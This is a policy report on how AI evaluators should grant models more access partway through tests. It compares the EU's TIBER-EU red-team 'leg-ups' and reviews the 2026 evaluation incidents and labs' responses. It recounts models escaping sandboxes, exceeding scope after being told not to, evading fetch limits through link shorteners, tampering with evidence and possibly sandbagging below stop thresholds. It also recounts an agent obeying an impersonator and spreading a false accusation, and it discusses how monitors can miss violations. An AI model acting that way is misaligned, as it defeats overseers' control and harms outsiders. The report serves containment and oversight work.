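In each dispute over notice, the people with the most to lose from reporting were the first to decide whether they had to. EcoHealth decided that its annual report was enough, and Boston University decided that it didn't have to inform NIAID. Because the rules were open to interpretation, both could reach a convenient answer without hiding anything.

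Suppose reporting a dangerous result costs a laboratory one year of funding, and failing to report it costs five years if the government finds out. A laboratory that cared only about money would report the result only if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in five. Most scientists care about much more than money, but a rule that relies on self-reporting works better when somebody else can see the measurement too.

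Outside oversight isn't enough by itself either. NIH was independent of EcoHealth and had worried about this research, but it took almost two years to ask for the missing report. Independent review protects people only if the reviewer receives results promptly and is required to examine them.

Self-regulation also deserves some credit. The bird flu researchers stopped their work without a legal order, and EcoHealth itself proposed the stop condition that it was later accused of ignoring. Researchers often know best which measurement would be alarming, so it makes sense to ask them to name it before the experiment, but less sense to let them decide afterwards whether it counts.

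### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A biologist who wants to change an experiment usually has to order materials and grow something, which takes time and gives colleagues a chance to notice. But an evaluator can connect a model to the internet in seconds. Practical delays therefore do less to support a rule that evaluators must ask first, and an evaluator acting on a hunch may finish before a committee could meet.

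AI evaluators also do far more runs than virologists do experiments. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered 141,006 runs. A stop condition that gave a false alarm in one run out of a thousand would have gone off about 141 times, and people who get that many false alarms start to ignore them. Late notice is also a bigger problem in AI evaluation than in virology. All 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July 2026 incident happened within four days, so even a monthly report could have arrived after the last one.

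The largest difference is that a virus doesn't know about the limit on its growth. A model might learn that evaluators will pause the study if it succeeds in more than, say, 20% of its runs, and deliberately stay below that. It might also tamper with the evidence, as the agent in AISI's worst run did. A measurement below the limit is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a capable model than for a virus, even if the measurements are equally precise.

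AI evaluators have an advantage in record-keeping. NIH and EcoHealth argued for years over whether two reports described the same experiment. With a complete log of the time, settings and transcript of each AI run, evaluators could answer that question in minutes. But the log may be hard to get if an outside supplier runs the test environment and holds the records, as the Wuhan institute held EcoHealth's notebooks. Evaluators also have to keep the log where the model can't change it, as the spoofed transcripts from the Hugging Face incident show.

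Unlike virologists repeating an animal experiment, evaluators can also restart a model from a saved point and change a single detail, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Runs with live internet access are harder to reproduce.

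## How do human security testers change the scope of a test midway?

Security testers, whom companies hire to break into their computers, agree to the conditions of a test in writing before they start. They also have a routine procedure for helping a tester who gets stuck, which is the closest existing guide for an evaluator who wants to give a struggling model more access.

### Permission to attack

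In a penetration test, specialists attack a computer system, often in isolation, to find its weaknesses. A red team test imitates a whole attack on an organisation, so the testers may deceive its staff as well as break into its machines. In most countries, either would be a crime without the owner's permission. Testers therefore need that permission in writing, and it protects them only for what it covers. If a bank lets them attack its payment system, they still need a supplier's permission before they carry on into that supplier's server.

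Testers call the written terms the rules of engagement. The European Union has detailed ones for the financial sector. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks maintain a framework called TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red-teaming). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025), they revised it in February 2025 to match new technical rules under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains those rules, which set out which firms must be tested and how. It calls the tests threat-led penetration tests, although they are really red team tests.

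The testers spend at least 12 weeks attacking live systems that the firm uses to serve customers, so a mistake could interrupt payments or destroy data. The employees who defend the systems don't know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. A small control team inside the firm manages the test, and test managers from a public authority oversee it.

| Question | Answer under the regulation |
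|---|---|
| What may the testers attack? | Systems in a scope document that the firm's management body and the authority have both approved |
| Which methods may they use? | Those that the test plan allows, within ethical limits on deceiving staff |
| What must they never do? | Destroy equipment or include out-of-scope systems without authorisation, change data in an uncontrolled way, or deliberately interrupt critical functions |
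| Who can suspend the test? | The head of the control team, in exceptional circumstances that put data, property or critical services at risk |
| Who can change the plan? | The head of the control team and the test managers, who must both approve |

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), testers prepare for the test by giving the control team as many as possible of the domain names, email addresses and file fingerprints they will use, so that the team can tell their attack from a real one. The testers name one manager as the point of contact but also share contact details for the rest of the testing team. All parties store their messages as evidence of who approved what.

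### What needs approval and what doesn't

Any later change to the test plan also needs two approvals, including changes to its timeline, scope, target systems or flags (the objectives the attackers try to reach). Testers report their progress at least once a week, and the ECB would ideally like a daily meeting, so a tester who finds an interesting server outside the scope can ask about it fairly soon.

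The ECB also wants testers to keep some freedom to improvise, even with methods that aren't in the plan. This seems to conflict with the rule that any change to the plan needs approval. A sensible reading is that testers may try a new way into an agreed target, provided the plan doesn't forbid it, but may not pick a new target. They have to report any deviation afterwards. An evaluator could similarly let a model try any method inside the cyber range but require a decision before anyone changes the range's boundary.

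### Helping an attacker who is stuck

The European Commission's regulation defines a leg-up as assistance or information that the control team gives the testers so that they can continue along an attack path. It applies only when the testers cannot advance on their own and have no other reasonable alternative, including when they lack time or resources.

The control team provides the leg-up, and the authority has to agree to it. Before the test, the test plan lists the help that the testers might need for each expected attack path. The ECB asks the testers to state what each leg-up involves, how to request it, who will grant it and by when. The control team and the test managers can add or adapt leg-ups during the test, but only if both approve.

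*Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, by mnemonic, a security company that carries out these tests, justifies leg-ups by comparing a red team with an advanced attacker. The attacker may have six months to two years, while the red team has four to six weeks per scenario. Real attackers may also have a government's money, and they can use cruel pretexts that an ethical tester wouldn't. A leg-up makes up for one of these differences.

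The company sorts leg-ups into three kinds and prefers the one that helps least. The last column of this table shows the same idea applied to the model that couldn't download a tool.

| Kind of help, smallest first | Example from mnemonic | Possible equivalent for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Network addresses of a system with almost no documentation | Tell it that a substitute tool is already installed |
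| Assistance | An administrator logs in to a server that the testers control | Fetch the tool and copy it into the sandbox |
| Access | The control team plants the testers' software on a web server | Open a connection to the site that distributes the tool |

The administrator's login shows how carefully testers can design this sort of help. The testers had taken over a Windows server that a powerful administrator used occasionally. They wanted to steal the digital ticket that Windows creates when somebody logs in, but they might have had to wait a long time for the administrator to log in. The control team found another administrator with the same privileges and had him log in instead. The testers still had to steal and use the ticket, which left the same traces for the defenders to find as a real theft. If the control team had given them a password, the test would have skipped that step.

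As a leg-up, mnemonic won't ask the firm to switch off security controls or give the testers direct access to a flag. It also avoids uncontrolled access that could disrupt the business, unless an expert guides the testers. A leg-up granted in one scenario doesn't carry over to another, even if the testers need the same help again.

If a leg-up isn't enough, the control team can propose that attackers and defenders continue the exercise together. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) treats this as a last resort for a test that would otherwise end early, and the test manager must agree. Working together changes the test much more than a leg-up does, because the defenders learn that they are in a test.

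### From a stuck attacker to a recorded result

In one of mnemonic's scenarios, the testers imitated a group that breaks into web servers and plants a web shell, a small program that lets an attacker run commands on the server from outside. Only a few of the firm's servers were relevant, and after weeks of attempts the testers hadn't found a usable weakness in any of them.

The testers first asked for information and received some file paths on the servers. From these they learned of new parts of the site, but they still found no way in. They then proposed that the control team plant a web shell for them. They argued that groups of this calibre had broken into such servers before, and that the firm would learn more from seeing what happened after a break-in than from further weeks of searching for a way in. The authority agreed. The testers wrote the web shell, the control team installed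 it, and the testers completed the scenario from there.

The company recommends a standard record for every leg-up. Filled in for this one, it would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Leg-up | Control team installs a web shell on an internet-facing server |
| Reason | Saves time and resources |
| Type | Access |
| Compensates for | No exploitable weakness found in the time available |
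| Condition for using it | Two weeks of external testing without success, and an information leg-up that led nowhere |
| Status | Approved and received |

The condition in the fifth row is particularly useful because it makes the testers try first. The firm then learns how well its outer defences hold, and the defenders get a fair chance to notice the attempts. The condition also stops the testers from asking for help whenever the work becomes tedious.

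The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the final report to mention leg-ups both in the summary for senior management and in the account of each scenario. The report must also include deviations from the plan and failed attack paths. Here, the firm's directors would learn that the testers did not get in by themselves, and what they did once they were let in. The weakness the testers found inside is still real, since any attacker who got that far could exploit it, but the test provides no evidence that the servers were easy to break into.

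The guidance doesn't require a label on each finding that depended on a leg-up, so a reader who skips to the list of findings can't tell which ones did without checking the rest of the report. The authority also issues an attestation that the test took place. The regulation requires the attestation to include details such as the dates and the functions tested, but not the leg-ups. Similarly, when an AI evaluation is reported as one number in a table, the fact that the model was given more access partway through can easily be left out.

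### Red teaming that follows a surprise

Researchers also use "red teaming" to mean deliberately trying to make an AI model misbehave. This work is often much more open-ended than a security test of a bank, because researchers don't know in advance which failures they are looking for and may base their next experiment on a strange response.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this kind. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents built with OpenClaw, the open-source software that AISI also used in its sandbox experiment. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with email, a memory that lasted between conversations, and an account on the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command, use their tools without restriction, and rewrite their own operating instructions. Some also had administrator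 rights.

Because the agents had such wide access from the beginning, the researchers had little left to grant. They did help the agents a good deal during set-up. For example, when one agent, Ash, couldn't register for an email account, they helped it register and found software it could use to send messages. Scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, and on 10 February the researchers upgraded OpenClaw to a version that fixed part of the problem. They describe the upgrade as a repair and give its date, so readers can at least tell which results came before it.

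Curiosity had more influence on what the researchers asked the agents to do. One owner thought two agents were stuck in an endless exchange of messages, panicked, and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers still found the idea interesting and tried to produce a real loop. The first three attempts ended or went in another direction, but on the fourth, two agents kept talking for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

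Another surprise led to an experiment after the two weeks ended. One agent had warned another, unprompted, that a researcher's requests looked manipulative. To see whether agents would also spread false warnings, the researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told it to publicise an invented accusation against a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and to others outside it. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, but couldn't because of an unrelated suspension. The researchers didn't need to give the agents new access in either case, so nothing prompted them to reconsider the risk.

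Shapira and colleagues describe the servers as isolated and the Discord channels as private, but the agents could still reach the public. Ash published a post on Moltbook that named six researchers without their consent. After another post, people outside the laboratory told the team that somebody else's agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The known effects on outsiders were small, but a false accusation about a real person could have done lasting damage if the suspension hadn't blocked the post. Researchers can do some of this work without putting outsiders at risk. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents already in use, kept its experiments in sandboxes.

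The open-ended method suited the team's aim, which was to find out whether serious weaknesses existed, not how often agents fail. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them succeeded. The team did not document every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the eleven main cases.

### Who is being tested?

A leg-up does less harm to a test of a bank than it would to an AI evaluation. The test measures the bank's defences, and if the control team helps the attackers past one of them, it can still learn about all the defences behind it. In a capability evaluation, any help goes to the model whose ability the evaluator is trying to measure.

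This doesn't rule out leg-ups for models, but the evaluator has to report what the model did before the help separately from what it did afterwards.

Consent is a more serious difference. When a control team plants a web shell, it exposes its own firm's systems, and the people accepting the risk have authority over them. An evaluator who gives a model internet access exposes people who have not agreed to the risk. No control team could give its testers a leg-up into a stranger's computer. By this standard, the evaluator may copy the missing tool into the sandbox, because the sandbox is hers. Opening the internet would also fail the regulation's other condition, because copying the tool is a reasonable alternative.

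The evaluator may also combine roles that a European test separates. In that test, the testers ask for help, the control team supplies it, and someone outside the firm has to agree. In the running example, the evaluator could think of the change, approve it and carry it out herself. A colleague with the power to refuse would restore some of the separation.

### Can a model be a party to the rules?

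Human testers use the internet throughout a test and can reach almost any computer connected to it. They stay within the scope because they understand the agreement they signed and know what could happen to them if they broke it. The European Commission's regulation adds to these incentives. A team from outside the firm needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two further testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. It also needs insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, so there should be money to compensate anyone harmed by a mistake.

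A model has no career to lose and can't pay damages, so somebody else has to answer for what it does, and it isn't always clear who. When Ash wiped its own email set-up at the request of a person who wasn't its owner, Shapira and colleagues asked, but didn't settle, whether the fault lay with that person, the owner, the developers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model.

The 2026 incidents give good reason to doubt that a model will treat a boundary as a professional would. Some of the models attacked real companies that they had reached by accident, and in AISI's simulated rerun, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after an explicit instruction not to. But models don't always treat whatever they can reach as permitted. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher tried to persuade an agent called Jarvis to alter stored emails directly on the disk it shared with the mail server, arguing that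 its designers must have given it this access for a reason. Jarvis refused repeatedly and would only use the normal email interface. An evaluator can't tell beforehand which way a model will behave.

She also needs the model to recognise who is allowed to change the rules. A human tester who gets an odd message about a new target can phone the control team. Ash was much easier to fool. When a researcher changed his Discord name to that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed that his account number didn't match and refused his requests. But when he opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash accepted him as the owner, deleted its own memory files on his instructions, and gave him administrative control.

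Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash followed the new rules, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server when the document listed them as banned. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. If a model reads its scope from a file, anyone who can edit the file can change the scope. During a live test, that might include someone on the internet or the model itself.

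An amendment can also get lost when the software summarises a long run. The summary may leave out a sentence from the third day saying that a certain server is now off limits. A human tester who forgot such a message would still have it in his inbox.

European regulators require technical limits as well as a signature, even for human testers. Testers must use "scope and date kill switches", which presumably disable their tools outside the agreed targets or after the agreed date, and must remove any hidden ways in that they created. An evaluator testing a model has to rely mainly on such technical limits. While a control team can add a server to a human tester's scope by sending an approved message, the evaluator would give the model access to that one server and keep everything else blocked. She should still tell the model what has changed.

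## What rules have laboratories and testing bodies adopted since the 2026 incidents?

Anthropic, AISI, OpenAI and Irregular all announced changes after the incidents, and Anthropic's are the most detailed. In early July 2026, models in AISI's cyber tests had internet access by default. By late October, AISI required evaluators to justify that access, and Anthropic did not allow live internet connections in internal evaluations at all.

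### Anthropic's practices for cyber tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing old transcripts and found signs of internet access. By 31 August it had resumed them under new practices. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them internally. The practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber tests with its own scaffold, sandbox or agents, but not to customers who use released models with the safeguards on.

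Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Under the new practices, cyber evaluations run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators verify all this before every evaluation.

They also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, the internet stays off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic wants partners to do this at length, because a study may involve thousands of runs. By the rule of three, even 300 failed attempts are compatible with an escape rate of 1%, or ten escapes in 1,000 runs, though a model told to escape should try harder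 than one busy with another task. The test also depends on the model making an honest attempt, so it could miss the ability in a model that is hiding it.

Next, evaluators must confirm that the task is solvable in principle. Anthropic gives the same reason AISI gave after its faulty prompt: agents that can't complete a task often look for other routes. Under this rule, the evaluator whose model couldn't download a tool would have had to check beforehand that the range was solvable without the tool.

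Every prompt must state which targets, actions and networks are in scope, and it must phrase the limits as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, as it did in Irregular's environment, but "You should not access the internet" still makes sense. Fixing the wording is easy and worthwhile, but it can't be the main protection, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in simulation even after being plainly told not to.

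Finally, a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. Anthropic has also built an internal classifier that detects escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and blocks the action before it runs.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that monitoring a cyber test is hard because the model is supposed to attack things, so ordinary monitoring software flags most of its legitimate work. The real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. A monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of good runs would therefore end about 100 of them for every real incident it caught. If those tended to be the most inventive runs, the model's measured success rate would also be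 too low, so evaluators need to report how many runs the monitor ended.

Searching old transcripts is easier than monitoring a live run because there is time to check results twice, while a live monitor has to decide before the next command runs. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, the first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and a second scan by Claude narrowed these down to the four known incidents.

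### Who can still get a connection?

Anthropic accepts that some cyber evaluations need internet access. Under its August practices, Anthropic and the outside evaluator decide case by case whether to allow it for pre-release models. They must determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model leaves its declared scope.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access, which was previously the default for cyber tests. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it no longer deliberately gave models internet access as standard practice.

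A request could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other, so it would make sense to require both. An evaluator with excellent monitoring might satisfy Anthropic that she could stop a bad run, but she can't justify a connection if she only wants a common tool that she could copy in. Someone studying how a model treats strangers online has a much better justification, but may have no reliable way to stop the model before it contacts one.

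AISI is also building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, and monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. It has added checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. The network error on Zero Energy suggests that these checks won't catch everything.

AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend tailoring the sandbox to the design of the evaluation. For example, a written test may need no network, while a cyber range needs connections among its practice machines and perhaps to a local store of tools. The July incident suggests that evaluators also need to match the isolation to the model's capability. AISI's newer principle that containment shouldn't depend on a model's good behaviour supports the same conclusion.

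AISI has not said who accepts a justification or what it must contain. If evaluators judge their own justifications for the connection, the new rule may not change much.

### Anthropic's cut in October

The August practices covered cyber evaluations, but within six weeks Anthropic disclosed problems outside that area. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites (including the false tip to the Philadelphia police), got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than its cyber incidents and found minimal real-world impact. Some involved websites of US government agencies, so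 Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

In the link-shortening cases, the model had been given restricted web access and used an outside service to get past the restriction. An evaluator who tries to solve the problem by granting access to only a short list of sites is therefore relying on none of those sites helping the model reach others.

In response to the incidents, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) also reports the cut. Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. ABC News reports that it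 is changing that training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced by early December that it had restored access. Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether it should, because "confident" isn't a measurable standard. Anthropic could have set one, such as the share of staged violations its monitors must catch, or at least a date for reviewing the decision.

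The cut covers internal evaluations, but the August practices still let outside partners request internet access for cyber tests. A partner could therefore get internet access for an Anthropic model that Anthropic's own staff can't give it, although Anthropic might well refuse the request. The word "live" presumably still allows saved copies of websites, so Anthropic could test how well a model searches without letting it submit anything to the police.

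### What OpenAI and Irregular promised

On 4 August, OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks. The review would cover how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and assesses requests to enable internet access or lower a model's safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. OpenAI planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to work on shared practices.

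These are good questions, but the announcement answered none of them. The procedure for assessing requests is promising for mid-study changes because it can handle a request that arrives on the third day of a study, which a rule about how an evaluation must begin would not cover.

Irregular disabled the evaluation that had caused the trouble and reviewed its logs. It is also expanding its manual review of what models do and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans a clearer process for agreeing on the set-up of each test with customers and documenting it. If Anthropic and Irregular did have different expectations about the network, this last remedy addresses the cause most directly.

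Irregular will also recheck the names of its fictional companies before each run. When it designed the test, it checked the fictional target's name but missed an obscure real domain. Someone could also register a matching domain after the check. A test's conditions can therefore change even if no evaluator changes a setting, so approving the test once is not enough.

Irregular deferred the question of when a pre-release evaluation should have internet access to a planned white paper on best practices. OpenAI said in August that it looked forward to contributing to the paper.

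Any new procedure will have to be quick, because Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete evaluations of at least thousands of simulations. If a decision about internet access takes a week, evaluators on that schedule will have to go without it or find a way around the procedure.

### Rules about evaluators' access to the model

The EU's code of practice, the Frontier Model Forum's guidance and the work of several research groups predate the July incidents. They mostly cover evaluators' access to the model rather than what the model itself can access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reviews them for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London.

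| Source | What it provides |
|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) | Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, including versions without safeguards where appropriate |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models before release and has voluntary agreements with developers |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (August 2025) | Outside evaluators should confirm that developers' tests are sound, check safety claims with independent methods, and add capacity |

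The code doesn't define what access is sufficient or appropriate, as Hurel and colleagues point out. A signatory could meet the commitment by providing a model with its safeguards off, and evaluators would still have to decide what that model may connect to. In the United States, the agreements with each developer would presumably set any limits on network access.

RUSI's matrix gives an indicative severity for each of seven security risks under six types of evaluator access. Hurel and colleagues drew it up with help from 39 experts and funding from Google. They also use the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues proposed in January 2026: black-box, grey-box and white-box. At the middle level, an evaluator sees some of the model's internal workings and may retrain it.

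One type of access in the matrix, "environment and scaffolding", includes affordances such as running code, network connections and credentials. But Hurel and colleagues concentrate on what people might do with the access, such as stealing the model or misusing a password. They define misbehaviour by the model itself as a separate category and mostly leave it aside. If the evaluator with the stuck model had white-box access, the matrix would help the developer judge the risk that she leaks the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but it wouldn't help her judge the risk that the model writes to a stranger.

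One of their seven risks, "access persistence", also applies well to models. It means that an outsider's access stays active after the authorised period has ended, and the remedy is a time limit on access. With a model, someone may open a connection for one run and nobody closes it, so by the next study people treat it as part of the normal setup. AISI's standing internet connection lasted too long in much the same way.

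### The rules side by side

The next table compares what the four organisations announced between August and October 2026. "None" means the announcement contained no such rule, and "under review" marks the questions OpenAI said it would examine.

| | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No internet in cyber tests; since October, no live internet in any internal evaluation | No automatic internet access in cyber tests | Under review | Left to the white paper |
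| Who decides on access | Anthropic together with the outside evaluator | Not named | Under review | To be agreed with the customer |
| Evidence required | Out-of-scope runs can be reliably detected and halted | An active justification | Under review | None |
| Monitoring | During the run, with power to end it | During the run, able to flag or block actions | Under review | Better log monitoring and more manual review |
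| Expiry of access | None | None | None | None |
| Disclosure | Published incident reports; METR review | Published incident report; METR review planned | Rules on notifying incidents under review | Further findings "where relevant" |
| Change made mid-study | None | None | None | None |

The disclosure row covers only incidents. None of the four promised to tell readers when evaluators gave a model more access during a study that had no incident, although European security testers must report even minor help they receive.

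### The missing rule for a change midway

The new rules deal best with accidents. Verification should catch unintended connections, and Anthropic's internal classifier should stop a model that finds one anyway. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic and AISI have at least the beginnings of a procedure for planned access.

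Access granted out of curiosity fits neither case. Suppose the evaluator's sandbox passed every check on Monday, and on Wednesday she opens an internet connection to see what the stuck model will do. She verified the environment before the evaluation began, as Anthropic's practices require, but it was closed then. The sandbox from which the model tried to escape was also closed. The prompt still tells the model not to access the internet, so a model that obeys won't use the connection, and one that uses it breaks its instructions with her encouragement.

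On a strict reading, a new configuration is a new evaluation, so the evaluator has to repeat every check, rewrite the prompt and ask for permission. This is surely the safest reading, and it fits the purpose of the practices. But Anthropic doesn't state it explicitly, and an evaluator with 48 hours to finish has good reason to prefer a looser one.

The monitor might enforce the strict reading by accident. If she opens the connection without updating the scope the monitor uses, the monitor should treat the model's first request to an outside site as a violation and end the run. She would then have to tell somebody what she had changed. This works only if she can't edit the monitor's instructions alone.

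### Do sealed tests hide the danger?

The main objection to isolating models during tests is that real attackers have internet access. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because without it a test is less realistic and does less to reduce the risk of misuse after release. The evaluation in which its models reached a real company was meant to show whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a production database. Such a theft begins with reconnaissance, and a real thief would certainly go online to do it. If a developer adopts lighter safeguards because a model scored poorly in a sealed test, isolation could harm the public.

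None of the organisations denies this. AISI says its network controls are meant to preserve realism while constraining the model. OpenAI wants to keep the value of rigorous independent testing as practices catch up with the models. Anthropic has moved further towards isolating its own evaluations and accepted some loss of realism, at least for now. None of their announcements gives a figure for how much a sealed sandbox lowers a model's score.

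Testing a model without internet access makes the test less realistic, but this matters only when the model fails. If it completes an attack without a connection, the developer would learn little more by adding one. Evaluators can therefore run the sealed test first and, if the model fails, add copies of the tools and documents that an attacker would have downloaded. If the model still fails, the developer can allow for the remaining uncertainty by keeping its safeguards stricter than the score alone would justify.

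Such a margin has a drawback, since strict safeguards also hinder people who defend networks for a living. But this affects the developer and its customers, who can at least see the problem and argue about it, whereas a live test that goes wrong harms somebody like the maintainer of the software project, who never agreed to take part. Unless evaluators can show that a sealed test misses something large, isolation seems the better default for measuring capability.

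Propensity is harder to test without live access. A live connection and a real form to fill in let Anthropic learn that Claude Haiku 4.5 would send the police a false tip. Without that connection, its evaluators will need imitation websites, or records of how people use the released models, to find out whether the next model would do the same. They will also need this kind of evidence before they can say they are confident enough to restore the connection.

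## What should a protocol for granting access contain?

An evaluator who wants to give a stuck model internet access partway through a study has no published procedure to follow, but most of the parts of one already exist. Security testers agree in advance on the help they may need, biosafety committees review changes to experiments, and AI laboratories now check their sandboxes before each evaluation. The protocol described here combines practices like these. Nobody has tried it as a whole, and its numbers are only illustrations.

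### Published proposals

The closest existing proposal is in *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026). Lu points out that, unlike ordinary software, an AI agent that fails a test can change its strategy by planning again, looking for another tool or writing one itself. An evaluation can therefore turn into a search for any way to pass, which may include using the internet.

Lu's main remedy is to put the sandbox inside a second, independent boundary. Evaluators can relax controls in the sandbox while the outer boundary stays closed. Monitors sit between the two boundaries, and a simulated copy of an outside system can be placed there too. If a model breaks out of the sandbox, the run can continue, so evaluators can see what it does next without exposing anyone. They have to stop if something threatens the outer boundary, the run reaches a preset limit, or they can no longer monitor it adequately.

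An evaluator could explore a good deal between the two boundaries. Lu also wants an independent check whenever a change to the environment could affect a safety control, but doesn't say who may approve a wider connection or on what evidence.

Other authors have proposed granting access in stages. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which deals with AI that controls physical devices, describes a sequence from an offline benchmark through simulation and real hardware to a supervised field trial. Each stage drops a different simplifying assumption, so each needs different containment. For AI agents in ordinary use, US and Australian cyber agencies similarly recommended in May 2026 that agents be deployed progressively, starting with lower-risk tasks, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

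### A ladder of access

Network access for the model that couldn't download a tool could have five levels. Each level's stop conditions also apply at all higher levels, unless the grant specifically permits the action that would trigger them.

| Rung | Evidence needed to get there | Limits | Stop the run if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline | The sandbox passes its checks, and the range is solvable as designed | The only connection leads to the model itself | Any other traffic leaves, or monitoring fails |
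| 2. Local copy of software packages | Several runs end at the same missing tool | A fixed copy with no link to the outside | The model takes over the machine that holds the copy |
| 3. Read-only access to approved sites | The model needs material that nobody can copy in advance | Sites listed one by one; no forms, logins or uploads | The model gets around a limit or reaches another site |
| 4. Open web without credentials | A decision depends on live behaviour, replicas can't settle it, and monitors reliably catch staged violations | A person approves every action beforehand; few runs | The model tries to contact someone, open an account or upload a file |
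| 5. Accounts or money | Clean runs on rung 4 in which the model could have done harm, and consent from the people it will deal with | One purpose-made account, a spending cap and a list of recipients | The model tries to contact anyone else or get a second account |

The ladder covers only the network, so an evaluator can add a tool without moving up a rung. Most capability studies could probably stay on the first two rungs.

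Even the lowest level of access needs checking. OpenAI's August review concerned outside testing, but *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes an "offline world" for OpenAI's own training and evaluation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the containment. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

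The second rung is much safer if the packages are a fixed copy with no outside link. Many organisations instead use a package proxy, a machine that fetches software from the internet on request. A model that takes over this machine may be able to get online itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for outside reviewers to work inside AI companies, suggests testing for this weakness.

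METR's evaluation software shows how to set up the list of sites on the third rung. An evaluator has to name each web host exactly, and the software rejects any entry that would cover every address under a domain. The evaluator can still allow access to the whole internet by entering an asterisk, so somebody else should check the list.

The list controls which sites the model can visit, but the evaluator also needs a filter that blocks form submissions and uploads. Even then, the access isn't quite read-only, because the model can send information to a site by including text in the web address it requests. It can also read whatever strangers have posted there, including passwords and instructions meant for other AI agents. Sites where anyone can publish are therefore poor candidates for the list, and link-shortening services shouldn't be on it.

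On the fourth rung, "without credentials" means only that the evaluators don't supply any. GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts for itself and used an access token it had found online, so the evaluators have to watch for both.

### How good does the monitor have to be?

Anthropic lets an outside evaluator connect a pre-release model only if it is possible to reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope. Evaluators could measure this reliability by staging violations and counting how many the monitor catches.

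Suppose the monitor catches all 60 staged violations. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to 5% of them. Now suppose the model goes out of scope in 20.9% of its runs, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's July tests. Over ten runs, the chance that the monitor misses at least one violation could be as high as

1 − (1 − 0.209 × 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

To get this down to 1%, the monitor would have to catch about 620 staged violations in a row. Real violations may also be harder to spot than staged ones, especially if the model is trying to hide them. And if the monitor notices an email only after the model has sent it, it is too late to prevent the violation. The fourth rung therefore requires a person to approve each action before the model takes it, as ARC Evals did in 2023. Approving each action is slow, but a study that needs live access may need only a few runs.

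A model's good behaviour on one rung is often weak evidence of how it will behave on the next, and the EU's step-by-step principle has the same limitation. Before moving up, the evaluator should therefore simulate the next rung between Lu's two boundaries and observe how the model behaves. If it attacks simulated strangers, she has good reason not to give it access to real ones. Good behaviour tells her less, because the model may have recognised the simulation.

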